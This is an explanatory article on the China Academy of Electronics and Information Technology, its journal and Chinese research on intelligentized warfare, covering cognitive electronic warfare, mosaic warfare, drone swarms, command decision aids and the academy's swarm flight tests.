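# The China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology and its journal on intelligentized warfare

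## The academy, its journal and the idea of intelligentized warfare

The China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology (中国电子科学研究院, or CAEIT) is a research institute in Beijing. It is part of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned group that supplies radar, communications and electronic warfare equipment to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The academy sponsors a Chinese-language technical journal named after it (中国电子科学研究院学报). Engineers and officers write in the journal about many subjects, including the use of artificial intelligence in war. Their papers on this cover jammers that learn from the radar signals they receive, aircraft crews that work with drones, and software that helps commanders make decisions. The PLA uses the term "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争) for the kind of war these technologies might bring.

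### CETC and the academy

The Chinese government set up CETC in March 2002 with the stated aim of using civilian electronics to benefit the PLA. Several institutes now in CETC were already large by then. *China Electronics Corporation*, an undated Federation of American Scientists (FAS) profile of an earlier state company, lists 5,500 staff at Institute 14 in Nanjing, 4,000 at Institute 54 in Shijiazhuang and 2,200 at Institute 10 in Chengdu. The group had 48 second-tier units and eight listed companies, and took in about 204 billion yuan ($32 billion) in 2017, according to China Services Info's *China Electronic Technology Group Corporation (CETC)*.

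Many of the institutes go by a number, and each has a speciality. The 14th, in Nanjing, develops radar. The 28th, also in Nanjing, works on command-and-control systems. The 29th, in Chengdu, works on electronic warfare (detecting, jamming, faking and protecting radio and radar signals). The 38th, in Hefei, designed the radar of the KJ-500 early-warning aircraft, as Defense News reported in *China reveals origin of AEWC radar* (2016).

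The academy's field is broader than that of these numbered institutes. It works on "integrated electronic information systems", the networks that join sensors, radios, command posts and weapons so that data from one can direct another. China Services Info lists such systems as one of CETC's seven defence product lines, alongside radar and electronic warfare. For an early-warning aircraft, for example, building the radar is a job for a specialist institute like the 38th, while getting the radar picture to fighters, ships and a headquarters on the ground in a form they can all use is a systems problem. The roles overlap, since the 28th also builds systems and the academy also tests hardware, including drones that it has flown in swarms.

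Foreign governments treat the academy as a military research body. *China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology*, an entry in OpenSanctions' database of sanctions and export controls, lists it as appearing on a US trade screening list and on Canada's list of named research organizations. These listings apply to the institution and do not show who wrote a given article in its journal.

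### The journal

The journal grew out of the *Electronic Science and Technology Review*, which dates from 1990, according to Oriprobe's *Journal of China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology*, an undated entry in a database of Chinese periodicals. The entry is a machine translation and is inconsistent about the sponsor. The header has the academy's name in romanized Chinese, but the text below it has "China Institute of Electronics", which sounds like a different body, the learned society 中国电子学会.

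The header is almost certainly right. According to the translated text further down, Wu Bangguo, then chairman of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, wrote out the title "China Institute of Electronics". Chinese journals often display their titles in a leader's handwriting, so the phrase must be the software's translation of the journal's name, which is also the academy's name.

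Wu took up his post in 2003, and the entry lists the journal's supervising body as the Ministry of Information Industry, which the government merged into a larger ministry in 2008. The entry therefore describes the journal at some point between those years, when it came out every two months, on the 20th, at 30 yuan a copy. Another body must supervise it now, and the entry is too old to show how often the journal appears today.

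Oriprobe gives the journal's scope as technical and academic papers on integrated electronic information systems, which the editors have interpreted broadly. Oriprobe's contents list for the third issue of 2011 includes a survey of cyber weapons, a simulation of laser deception jamming and a method for assessing data quality in military information systems. The same issue has papers on slot antennas and on peer-to-peer traffic in fibre networks, with no evident military content. The journal was therefore publishing military papers alongside ordinary electronics research years before Chinese leaders began to speak of intelligentized warfare.

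The journal's academic standing is harder to establish. The Chinese Institute of Electronics (中国电子学会, 2026), a learned society, sorts several hundred Chinese and foreign journals into three grades, but the academy's journal is not listed under its known title or serial number. A related journal, 电讯技术 (*Telecommunication Engineering*), is in the third grade. It is a monthly sponsored by CETC's 10th Institute and began in 1958, according to NAPSTIC's catalogue entry *电讯技术*. The society may not have thought the academy's journal good enough, or the journal may have a new title and serial number. The list does not include reasons.

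### Who writes in it

The journal publishes work by the academy's own staff, engineers at other CETC institutes, people in PLA units and military academies, and university researchers. This mixture is normal for the field. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of them, defence-industry researchers 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals managed, like the academy's, by the PLA, the defence industry or another part of the state.

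The groups also work together. Chinese radar companies study new designs such as cognitive radar alongside civilian universities like Beihang and Tsinghua and military ones like the National University of Defense Technology, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. A June 2026 call for papers on intelligent electronic countermeasures, from the journal 系统工程与电子技术 (2026) (*Systems Engineering and Electronics*), names eight specialists from the same mix of institutions. Four are at the National University of Defense Technology, two at civilian universities, and one each at CETC's 29th and 54th institutes.

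The academy sponsors its journal, much as a university might sponsor a law review, and an officer or professor who publishes there does not speak for the academy. Academy staff also publish in other journals. In 2017 Wang Li, a researcher at the academy, published an essay on AI in the military field in 科技导报 (*Science & Technology Review*). A search of only the academy's journal would miss the essay. Neither kind of article is PLA doctrine, which the armed forces issue themselves.

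Publication does imply a limited kind of official approval. Authors who submit to 系统工程与电子技术 must upload a certificate of security review with the manuscript. This means somebody has checked that the paper gives away no secrets, but not that they endorse its argument. Bresnick notes that secrecy limits the whole literature, because many authors have no access to sensitive programmes and those who do may not have permission to write about them. He does not claim that the authors he cites have any influence inside the PLA, and the same caution seems right for the academy's journal.

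### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

Chinese military writers divide modernization into three overlapping phases. Mechanization (机械化) centers on engines and firepower, in the form of tanks, aircraft and warships. Informatization (信息化) adds networks, precision weapons and operations in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Intelligentization (智能化) adds AI and autonomous machines. To disable an enemy radar, for example, a mechanized force sends bombers to the area. An informatized force locates the radar with its sensors and sends the coordinates over a network to a missile crew. An intelligentized force might send a drone whose software recognizes the radar and selects a response on the spot.

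The theory behind the sequence predates the enthusiasm for AI. Iida Masafumi of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies traces it to the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The book describes war as a combination of materials, energy and information. In its account, mechanized armies used materials and energy to win by physical destruction, but information would matter most in future. In 2015 the government's defence white paper still focused on preparing for "informatized local wars", Iida writes in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*.

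Official language then changed within a few years. In his speech to the 19th Party Congress in October 2017, Xi Jinping called on the PLA to complete basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and to speed up intelligentization. The defence white paper of July 2019 described war as moving towards informatized warfare, with intelligentized warfare "on the horizon". In the 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, the government told the military to "accelerate integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, so the third phase began before the first two were finished.

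None of these texts explains how an intelligentized war would be fought. The PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for one by June 2024, when Bresnick published his survey, and he considers the definitions deliberately vague. Individual authors have offered their own definitions, which differ. Li Shijiang and two co-authors, from the PLA's National Defense University, define intelligentized warfare as war "supported primarily by AI technologies and methods". Li Minghai, at the same university, defines it more broadly as integrated war on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains, with intelligentized weapons connected by an Internet of Things. Neither definition specifies how much AI a war must involve to count as intelligentized.

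They also disagree about whether it would be a new kind of war. Li Minghai thinks it would, because in his account each age fights the way it produces. Agricultural societies fought with spears and industrial ones with tanks, and an economy in which AI does the calculating will fight with intelligentized weapons. Wang Li, the academy researcher, sees more continuity and describes military intelligentization as the "inheritance and development" of informatization. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering takes a position between the two. He argues that the new warfare must be a higher form of informatized warfare because AI is a branch of information technology, but that it could still prove revolutionary if the technology develops far enough. Iida judges this last position to be the closest to common ground in the PLA.

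If intelligentization grows out of informatization, a military with weak networks and poor data has to fix those first. If it is a fresh start, a country that is behind can hope to pass the leader, and Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, has called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake on the curve. Wang Li's essay draws on both views. Wang wants AI to control existing mechanized and informatized weapons and China to pursue "disruptive technologies", arguing that the first power to break through will set the rules.

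### A drone and a radar

Much of the argument about AI in combat is about time, and Chinese authors often explain it using an American model, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, argued that both sides in a fight repeat this cycle continually, and that the faster side leaves the other reacting to a situation that has already changed.

A drone on patrol, for example, may come within range of an enemy radar. Its receiver picks up a train of pulses (observe). Software compares their frequency, length and spacing with a library of known emitters, and identifies the source as probably an air defence radar that is tracking the drone (orient). The drone could report the position, turn away, jam the signal or attack the transmitter, and a person or machine has to choose (decide). The drone then carries out the choice (act). The radar crew may respond by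 changing frequency or switching off, and the cycle starts again.

Chinese strategists expect AI to shorten this loop. Receivers and transmitters are already fast, so the time saved in the example would probably come from the two slow steps, identifying an unfamiliar signal and getting a decision from a person who may be hundreds of kilometres away. A learning system could help identify the signal. Whether it could speed up the decision depends on how much authority the person keeps, and writers on autonomy usually distinguish three degrees.

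With a human in the loop, the drone identifies the radar, sends its finding to an operator and waits for approval before jamming it. With a human on the loop, the drone starts jamming by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. With a human outside the loop, the operator launches the drone with orders to suppress radars in an area, and the drone does so without further human input.

The degree of human control can change during a mission. The first two degrees require a working radio link, and a radar site worth attacking is likely to have jammers nearby. If the link fails, a drone with a human in the loop can no longer jam anything. A drone with a human on the loop carries on, but nobody can stop it, so the human is in effect outside the loop until the link returns. Speed has a similar effect, because an operator who has half a second to object cannot really supervise.

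In Iida's summary, Yuan Yun and two colleagues would vary AI's authority by level of command. At the tactical level, which includes choosing targets and permission to attack, they would give AI authority in fields such as air and missile defence, where humans react too slowly. They make exceptions for politically sensitive cases, special objectives and complex surroundings. At the campaign level, AI could take over part of the planning and the allocation of targets and resources. At the strategic level, people would still control weapons that can kill on a large scale and decide when to start and stop fighting.

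Under that scheme, the drone could jam the radar on its own, but an officer would have to approve if the radar stood somewhere sensitive, such as on a neutral country's border. Software at headquarters might help choose which radars to suppress first. Humans would still decide whether to open the campaign, however good the software became. Li Minghai is less sure of that last point, and suggests that with enough progress in neural networks, AI could come to make strategic decisions without human involvement. The PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published Li's article in January 2019 and Yuan's in April.

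## Review articles in the journal: electronic warfare, mosaic warfare and drone swarms

Authors in the academy's journal approach intelligentized warfare as engineers, often in review articles that end with recommendations. Other Chinese authors cite three of these reviews. Zhou Bo and colleagues wrote in 2014 about cognitive electronic warfare and cyber warfare (基于"OODA环"理论的认知电子战与赛博战探析). In 2021, Pan Qi and Ma Zhiqiang reviewed research on mosaic warfare, an American concept (马赛克战研究发展综述). In 2022, Zhang Bo and colleagues covered drone swarms and ways to counter them (空中无人蜂群作战发展现状及对抗策略研究).

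The citations list titles and page numbers, but not the authors' employers or conclusions. The editors gave each subject seven to nine pages. The evidence about the arguments comes from reviews of the same subjects by Chinese authors in other journals, and from articles that the academy's journal published in 2024.

### How a jammer learns

An ordinary jammer can jam only the radars in its library, using signals that engineers chose in advance. Cognitive electronic warfare attempts to overcome this limit with a system that learns from the signals it receives. Yang Ge, Liu Xin and Zhang Junzhou (2019), in *基于认知电子战的侦察技术* (on reconnaissance for cognitive electronic warfare), trace the term to a 2010 US military research programme that applied machine learning to the problem of equipment that adapts its own frequencies. Zhou's review, published four years later, links the idea to the OODA loop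 in its title, and the steps of cognitive electronic warfare fit that model closely.

A drone that meets an enemy radar must first detect its signal. Many radars, radios and jammers may be transmitting at once, so pulses from different sources reach the receiver mixed together. Software sorts the pulses by properties such as frequency, direction and timing into groups that each probably come from one transmitter. Yang and colleagues, at a shipbuilding research institute in Beijing, consider this sorting a serious weakness of older receivers, which cannot separate the sources quickly in a dense and changing environment. As a result, warnings come late and the jammer lacks guidance.

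Next the system identifies the source and its state. The state matters because a radar sweeping the whole sky is less dangerous than the same radar following one aircraft, and the two activities produce different pulse patterns. A library lookup works for a known radar in a known mode. For an unknown one, the software has to rely on its behaviour. For example, a transmitter that suddenly sends many more pulses towards the drone is probably tracking it, whatever its model. Yang and colleagues propose a process that can handle both known and unknown sources.

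Learning differs most from the older approach in how it chooses a response. In *Intelligent Electronic Warfare*, Gao, Zhang and Gu (2024) contrast traditional rule-based methods with the trend towards AI. A rule pairs a type of radar with a type of jamming, whereas a learning system compares how well each technique has worked before. Suppose that one technique has broken a radar's track in six of ten encounters, and another in one of two. The first has the better record, but two trials are too few to judge the second. A system that always picks the technique with the better record will never test whether the other is better, so it has to experiment sometimes, even though a failed experiment in combat may mean losing the drone.

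The system then judges whether the jamming worked. This is difficult because the drone cannot see the radar operator's screen and has to infer the effect from the radar's next signals. If the radar goes back to sweeping the sky, the jamming may have worked, or the crew may have handed the target to another radar. Finally, the system updates its stored knowledge so that the next encounter starts from a better estimate. *Key Technologies and Situation Analysis of Cognitive Electronic Warfare* (Liu Jiaqi, 2025) treats these last two steps, which it calls jamming assessment and the dynamic knowledge base, as key technologies alongside cognitive reconnaissance and cognitive jamming.

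Liu, who works at a national laboratory in Beijing, starts from the premise that the targets of electronic warfare are becoming cognitive, which makes traditional jamming less effective. Such targets could also deceive a jammer that learns. An adaptive radar could pretend to lose its target whenever the drone uses a harmless technique, so that the drone records a success and repeats it. A country could also transmit misleading signals in peacetime to fill an opponent's library with radars that do not exist, while keeping its real wartime modes off the air. Every step after the first depends on evidence that the enemy helps to produce. A fixed library is also vulnerable to false signals, but analysts have time to check each entry before adding it, which they cannot do when a system updates itself in flight.

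Much of the Chinese defence research system has since taken up cognitive electronic warfare. *Overview of cognitive electronic warfare*, by Huang, Wang and Zhao, comes from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Gao and colleagues are mostly from CETC's 29th Institute. *Electronic Warfare Architecture Design and Key Technology Research*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) at the 28th Institute, proposes a framework that joins jamming to situational awareness and radio frequency management. They consider the framework feasible based on an analysis of electronic warfare cases. Such an analysis can show that a design is coherent, but it does not test the design against an enemy who adapts to it.

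By 2026 the idea had spread beyond jamming. In the review *电磁频谱认知智能关键技术与未来展望*, Zhang Hairen and colleagues (2026) from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics describe a closed loop of sensing, cognition, decision and action for managing the whole radio spectrum. They put "spectrum large models", large AI models for radio signals, at its centre. They call the spectrum the sixth domain of war, but they also want to use the loop for 6G phones and low-flying civilian drones, where competition for frequencies isn't hostile.

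### Mosaic warfare

Mosaic warfare, the concept that Pan and Ma reviewed, takes its name from a comparison with jigsaw puzzles. A jigsaw piece fits in only one place, so losing it leaves a hole, while a mosaic has many simple tiles and the picture survives if a few go missing. An advanced fighter carries its own radar, jammer and missiles, so shooting it down removes all of them. A mosaic force spreads these functions over many cheaper units. One drone finds the target, another jams the defences and a ship fires the missile. If the first drone is shot down, another sensor takes its place.

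In *Mosaic Warfare*, Dai Mengyuan (2024) places the concept within the "third offset strategy", a US effort to stay ahead of rival powers through technology, including AI. Dai describes the aim as a war that the opponent cannot understand. An enemy who plans to blind a force by destroying its few radar aircraft needs to know which aircraft matter. If the force's units keep separating and regrouping, both that knowledge and the plan go out of date.

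Recombining units is also hard for the side that does it. With ten sensors, ten jammers and ten missile launchers in range, a staff has 1,000 ways to pick one of each for a single target, before it considers timing or fuel. American advocates therefore divide the work into human command and machine control. A commander might order a radar suppressed by dawn and set a limit on losses. Software checks which units are free and within reach, and offers a few combinations. The commander picks one, and the software sends out the orders and finds a replacement for any unit that drops out.

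This nominally keeps a human in the loop, but the commander chooses among perhaps three options and cannot inspect the other 997, so whoever wrote the software's criteria for a good option has made part of the decision. *Analysis of Mosaic Warfare Concept and Key Technologies Based on OODA Loop* (Gu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) includes "hybrid" intelligent decision-making, shared information and networked command among the technologies that a mosaic force needs.

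Gu and colleagues, at the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute, study how to defeat such a force. They consider it well concealed and flexible but weak in communications, command and logistics. Each weakness follows from the design. A fighter's radar and missiles are connected by wire, while a drone and a distant ship need a radio link that an enemy can jam, and many small units need fuel and repairs in many places. Gu and colleagues would attack the speed of the OODA loop through electronic warfare, "swarm against swarm" and a contest between intelligent algorithms. That contest could include feeding false data to the software that assigns units, which would let the defender exploit the risk of deception.

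A second article in the same issue, *Analysis of Combat Concept of "Mosaic Warfare" and Countermeasures*, is closer to a threat assessment. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2021), officers and researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy and a PLA unit in Urumqi, expect the American concept to affect how the PLA protects important targets and fights for control of the electromagnetic spectrum, and to make the outbreak of war more sudden. Their proposals cover theory, force-building, equipment and tactics.

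Dai is less certain that the Americans can make the concept work, and points to problems with the technology and the people who would use it. But Dai notes that the US has run years of experiments and many projects, and expects the results to drive the US military's intelligentization. A Chinese planner could accept that judgement and still decide against copying the whole concept, because parts of it, such as better data links, are useful to a force of any design.

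### Drone swarms and how to stop them

In a swarm, drones coordinate with one another, so a few operators can direct many aircraft. In *Development status and outlook of UAV clusters and anti-UAV clusters*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) attribute military interest in swarms to their low cost, large numbers and high degree of autonomy. The possible missions they list are reconnaissance behind enemy lines, decoys and jamming, combined search and attack, mass strikes and closing off an area.

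The case for mass strikes rests mostly on numbers and cost. A ship with 24 interceptors can stop at most 24 drones, so if 40 arrive, at least 16 get through. If a drone costs much less than an interceptor, the attacker spends less than the defender even on the drones that the ship shoots down. Coordination strengthens the case because the drones can arrive together from several directions.

Liu and colleagues think defence against swarms lags "seriously" behind offence. They work for research institutes in the Chinese arms industry, including one for air munitions at the state-owned manufacturer Norinco, and arms designers have a professional interest in finding gaps that need new equipment. The subject has since attracted plenty of attention, though. *无人机集群及反制技术发展现状* (Liu Wei and colleagues, 2025), a review of swarms and countermeasures, sorts the countermeasures into physical interception,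 electronic jamming, opposing swarms, and camouflage and hardening.

All of these defences have drawbacks. Interception faces the cost problem described above unless the interceptors are very cheap. Jamming can affect many drones at once, but it works best on those that depend on a radio link or satellite navigation, and more autonomous drones depend on these less. A defending swarm can match the attackers' numbers, but it has to tell its own drones from the enemy's in a crowded sky. Camouflage is meant to make drones miss, but some will still arrive.

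The defender also has to find the swarm first. Liu Wei and colleagues cover detection by radar, cameras, radio receivers and sound. Small drones return weak radar echoes, cameras need clear air, and radio receivers can't detect a drone that isn't transmitting, so a defender would want to combine several kinds of sensor. The defender then has to merge the sensor reports into one picture before the drones arrive, which is the kind of work the academy specialises in.

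The title of Zhang Bo's review in the academy's journal also covers both the state of swarm warfare and strategies against it. The two subjects are hard to separate for a country studying a foreign threat. Gu's group and Liu Wei's group both include swarms among the defences against swarms, which gives anyone who accepts their advice a reason to build them.

### Networks, teaming and language models in 2024

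The journal's 2024 articles deal more directly with Chinese needs. The one closest to daily military work concerns the library of electronic targets that a jammer relies on. In *Research on the Business Framework of the New Generation of Electronic Target Reorganization*, Li Gaoyun, Liu Xinzhuo and colleagues (2024) describe how analysts turn scattered, vague and contradictory material into reliable intelligence on these targets. For example, one report may place a radar on a hill on Monday and another a similar radar five kilometres away on Tuesday. An analyst has to decide whether the radar moved or there are two.

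Li and colleagues write that analysts have ever more text to read, struggle to extract the little that matters from masses of data, and seldom get as far as analysing how an enemy's systems work together. They propose a framework that uses large models and big data, and give some examples from engineering practice. Four of the five authors are at the 29th Institute of CETC, a military supplier. The fifth, Liu, belongs to PLA Unit 31307, also in Chengdu.

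A language model could plausibly help with such work by pulling places, dates and frequencies out of thousands of reports and marking the ones that conflict. It could also write a fluent entry that no report supports. If that entry reached the jammers' libraries, it would cause mistakes in the air, so an analyst would need to trace each entry to its source.

*Research on the Manned/Unmanned Cooperative Combat System and Key Technologies in the Army* (2024), by Zhao Nan of CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute, discusses human-machine teaming on land. Zhao attributes the difficulty of such teaming to the variety of army machines, changing surroundings, and the many ways soldiers and machines might work together. While an aircraft and its drone fly through mostly empty air, a ground robot has to follow troops through woods, streets and mud, and may lose radio contact behind a hill.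 The five-page article covers organization, modes of cooperation and key technologies, followed by suggestions for development.

Academy staff have also written about teaming in the air, but in another journal. *有人/无人机智能协同: 机遇与挑战* (Lü Jinhu, Ran Maopeng and colleagues, 2024) reviews the use of AI in teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Two of the four authors, Wang Chengcai and Wang Xiaomo, list the academy as an affiliation. The authors first contrast a pilot, who must keep the aircraft silent to avoid detection, with a drone, which can take risks because nobody is on board. They then note that some drones still need two or more operators on the ground. A pilot who is also flying an aircraft could hardly manage several such drones, so the drones would have to do most of the work themselves.

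Pinning control, one method they highlight, reduces the burden by steering a few members of a group and letting the others adjust to their neighbours. It suits a team with little radio capacity, another problem the authors discuss. They also review progress in making deep learning interpretable, so that people can see why a system recommends something. Pilots have little time to read explanations in a fight, so interpretability may be more useful beforehand, when engineers and crews decide which recommendations to trust. The authors submitted the article in October 2022 and it appeared online in April 2024, which is a long delay in a fast-moving field.

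The most ambitious proposal comes from the academy itself. In *Development Vision for Future Intelligent Network Information System*, Ma Zhiqiang, Qian Hongbao and Wang Jipeng (2024) argue that the rapid growth of AI is changing the technology of combat and that China needs an "intelligent network information system" in response. They set out the system's concept, capabilities and architecture. Ma Zhiqiang is a common name, but this is quite possibly the same person who co-wrote the 2021 mosaic review. If so, having studied how the Americans meant to connect many small units would have helped Ma design a Chinese network.

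Such a network could support a live simulation. Xiong and Li (2025), in *Digital twin battlefield*, distinguish their "digital twin", a model that real-time data corrects during a battle, from a wargame that takes in all its data before it starts. A commander could use the twin to test an order against the situation of the last few minutes. The twin would be only as current as the data it receives over the network, so jamming would leave it simulating an outdated situation.

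### American concepts and Chinese proposals

Much of the vocabulary in these articles, including the OODA loop, cognitive electronic warfare and mosaic warfare, came from the United States. One reason is that the Americans publish a great deal about their concepts, and a Chinese author who describes them runs little risk of revealing a Chinese secret. Foreign readers often look to such articles for Chinese plans, but a review of mosaic warfare is therefore good evidence that Chinese engineers follow US research and only weak evidence that the PLA intends to fight that way. The mosaic articles from Shanghai and the Early Warning Academy instead propose ways to break up a mosaic force.

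The recommendations for China are a better guide, but they vary in substance. Ma and colleagues call for stronger top-level design, forward-looking planning and new models of development, which could apply to almost any large Chinese technology programme. Shen Yanfeng, of a technology company in Wuhan, and Zhen Junyi, of the academy, are more specific in *The Preliminary Study on Intelligence Development of Airborne ISR Equipment* (2024), which covers surveillance aircraft. They survey progress in China and abroad, then identify Chinese needs in sensing, spectrum management and human-machine interaction that near-term technology could meet. They also ask for demonstrations, testing and a better distribution of research.

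The request for better top-level design suggests that authors at the academy were dissatisfied with what existed in 2024. Shen and Zhen's call for demonstrations likewise suggests that AI on surveillance aircraft was still unproven. Neither article shows that anyone who controlled funding agreed with these requests.

The English translation of Ma and colleagues' abstract refers to "our army's intelligent advantage in future wars" and to threats facing "our country". The Chinese abstract mentions neither the army nor the country in those places, only an intelligent advantage in future war and the threats it would bring. Ma and colleagues plainly have China in mind, but someone who read only the English could mistake an engineers' proposal for a statement on behalf of the PLA.

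Li and colleagues' article on target intelligence is the most likely to describe Chinese practice. It starts from a job that Chinese analysts already do, one of its authors serves in a PLA unit, and it includes examples from engineering work. It is evidence that people in the 29th Institute and the PLA were working on large models for target intelligence by 2024, but its abstract has no figures for accuracy or time saved, so how well the models performed is unclear.

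## Engineering research and flight tests by the academy

The academy's engineers publish some of their AI research in other journals, and the public knows their drone tests mostly from video. In April 2026 a team led by Li Fukai, a senior engineer at the academy, published a paper on AI and the physics of radio waves in 指挥控制与仿真 (*Command Control and Simulation*). Stephen Chen described the results for the South China Morning Post in *‘New form of war’* (2026), which The Star reprinted. The article gives several impressive figures but little of the technical detail an engineer would need to check them.

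### Radio waves and jamming

The upper atmosphere bends shortwave radio signals back to earth, and layers of air over the sea, called ducts, can carry a radar's signal past the horizon. A force that can predict these effects can tell which frequencies will get through and how far an enemy radar can detect targets. Chen links Li's team to a national laboratory for radio-wave propagation as well as to the academy. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Review on research progress of tropospheric duct and applications of artificial intelligence*, place a laboratory of that name at a research institute in Qingdao.

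One signal uses AI to interleave its pulses, which is meant to confuse a jammer. Under strong jamming, this cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 and raised throughput by nearly 300%. If the error rate refers to single bits, a 10,000-bit message (about 1,250 characters of plain English) would have about 1 wrong bit instead of about 100.

One wrong bit can still do harm, for example by changing a map coordinate. If errors are random, the chance that all 10,000 bits arrive intact is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. At the old error rate, the chance was practically zero. Radios send spare bits so that the receiver can correct errors, and a message with one error needs far fewer of them than a message with 100. That may explain part of the gain in throughput.

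The experiments took place at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, so the result is not the academy's own. Chen does not say how powerful the jammer was or whether it could adapt, which matters because a cognitive jammer is much harder to counter than one that keeps sending the same noise.

In field tests on 5G phone networks, software adjusted an antenna's beam within microseconds using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. Throughput rose by over 25% for users at the edge of a cell, where reception is worst. Chen does not name the testers. Li's team expects the method to help drones, ships and aircraft keep secure links in battle, but a phone mast stands in a known place, has mains power and seldom faces an enemy.

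The paper also covers simulation with physics-informed neural networks. These learn from data, but their training also penalizes answers that break known physical laws, so they can work with fewer measurements. Researchers have used one to model radio waves where air meets seawater, and Chen writes that this could allow "seamless" communication between drones and submarines. Engineers can use such a simulation to explore conditions that would be expensive to test at sea, and they can check it against measurements. However, seawater still absorbs the signal no matter how accurate the simulation is. At one megahertz, a radio wave loses about 86% of its power in the first 25 centimetres of seawater.

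Two of the boldest claims are forecasts, and Chen reports no test of either. The first is that AI could predict the best frequencies hours ahead, helping the PLA set up a 5,000-kilometre link without a satellite. Shortwave operators have covered such distances for about a century, so the advance would be in reliability, especially during solar storms or jamming. The second is a "self-evolving" network that would learn from its surroundings and reorganize itself.

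Li's team describes its examples as "application scenario case studies", and Chen does not credit any of the measured results to the academy. The paper therefore shows more about what the academy's engineers want to combine than about what they have built. Li's team also points to an American lead in collecting data, saying that US warships and early-warning aircraft carry equipment that monitors radio conditions in real time and that the US military routinely gathers data on the upper atmosphere over important seas. Software that forecasts frequencies would need similar measurements from the places where the PLA expects to fight.

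### Recommending plans to a commander

Research at the academy has also dealt with decisions at headquarters. In 2020 Shi Xin completed a thesis there, 联合作战方案智能推荐系统关键技术研究与实现, on key technologies for a system that recommends plans for joint operations, in which different services fight together. *Review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational scheme* (Jiao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites it. The thesis title includes the word "implementation" (实现), so Shi probably built a prototype, but the citation does not show how well it worked. Even a successful thesis would show only that the method satisfied its examiners, who are unlikely to have tried it in a headquarters during an exercise.

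Jiao and colleagues sort the methods for recommending plans into four groups: traditional, search-based, reasoning-based and learning-based. Suppose a commander has 12 aircraft to send against three radars. A traditional method scores a short list of plans with a formula. Plan A gets 8 out of 10 for speed and 4 for safety, and Plan B gets 5 and 9. If speed counts for 60% of the total and safety for 40%, Plan B wins by 6.6 to 6.4. If speed counts for 70%, Plan A wins by 6.8 to 6.2. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on weights that a person chose.

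Search-based methods generate plans that nobody has written in advance. Twelve aircraft can be assigned to three radars in 531,441 ways, even if every aircraft does the same job. A search program might score a few hundred random allocations, keep the best, and combine or alter them to make new ones. Jiao and colleagues consider such methods fast and widely applicable, but the quality of the results varies and the program may stop at a good plan without finding the best one. The methods also cope poorly with uncertainty and change. If a radar moves, for example, the program has searched for a plan based on the wrong position.

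Reasoning-based methods apply stored knowledge. The software might find an earlier operation against mobile radars and adapt its plan, or follow a rule that a drone must watch any radar that can move. These methods handle uncertainty better, but experts have to do a lot of work to write the rules, and a bad rule produces bad advice. The methods also need enough past cases. The review's references include studies of emergency plans for coal-mine floods and motorway accidents, which happen far more often than joint operations between major powers.

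In learning-based methods, a model learns on its own which features of a situation are associated with success. Once trained, it can recommend plans automatically, which suits fast-changing problems. Jiao and colleagues warn that this approach needs a lot of computing power and complete training data. Several of the studies they cite use strategy games such as StarCraft, where a program can play thousands of matches under fixed rules. A military model could learn from simulated battles in the same way, but the simulated enemy would behave only in ways its programmers had imagined.

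The commander still has to set the goal, the acceptable losses and the weights, and then choose a plan. If the three highest-scoring plans all send the aircraft in from the north, the commander has little real choice. *不确定信息下考虑相关性与多样性的作战方案推荐方法* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures how much the plans differ as well as how well each suits the mission. This method might replace the third northern plan with a slightly lower-scoring one that sends the aircraft in from the sea. The commander may also know things that the software does not, such as that one squadron's crews are exhausted.

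Jiao and colleagues submitted their review in October 2023, and none of its four groups is specifically for large language models. Chinese researchers have since moved on to AI agents. In March 2026, the journal that published Li's paper seven weeks later carried a description of a decision aid for battalion commanders by a team led by Bo Huang of the National University of Defense Technology. The team has built its agent into a command information platform, according to CW Pakistan (2026), a regional technology site. The citation of Shi's thesis can't establish that much progress, but the agent is the university's work, not the academy's.

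### Drone swarms in flight

The academy's best-known AI work is on swarms of fixed-wing drones. CETC publicized record flights in 2016 and 2017, followed by a more warlike test in 2020. A 2026 project by the National University of Defense Technology is a useful comparison.

| Date | Drones | Organization named | What the reports describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | 67 | CETC; one account adds Tsinghua University | A swarm flight presented at the Zhuhai air show |
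| June 2017 | 119 | CETC | Catapult launches, assembly in the air, division into groups, encirclement |
| Probably autumn 2017 | 200 | The academy in some reports, only CETC in others | A larger fixed-wing swarm |
| September 2020 | Up to 11 seen in formation | The academy | Launches from a truck and helicopters, mock attacks |
| January 2026 (broadcast) | 200 or more | National University of Defense Technology | One soldier directing drones launched from several vehicles |

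The academy's part in the first two flights is uncertain. CGTN's *China launches world-record swarm of 119 drones* (2017) credits both to CETC, while according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute, CETC and Tsinghua University released the 2016 video together. For the 200-drone flight, South China Morning Post's *China tests swarm of ‘suicide drones’ launched from a truck and helicopters* names the academy. Zhao Yanjie, who led the 119-drone project, also spoke for CETC about the 200-drone record. The academy may therefore have run the 119-drone flight too, but the reports do not state this.

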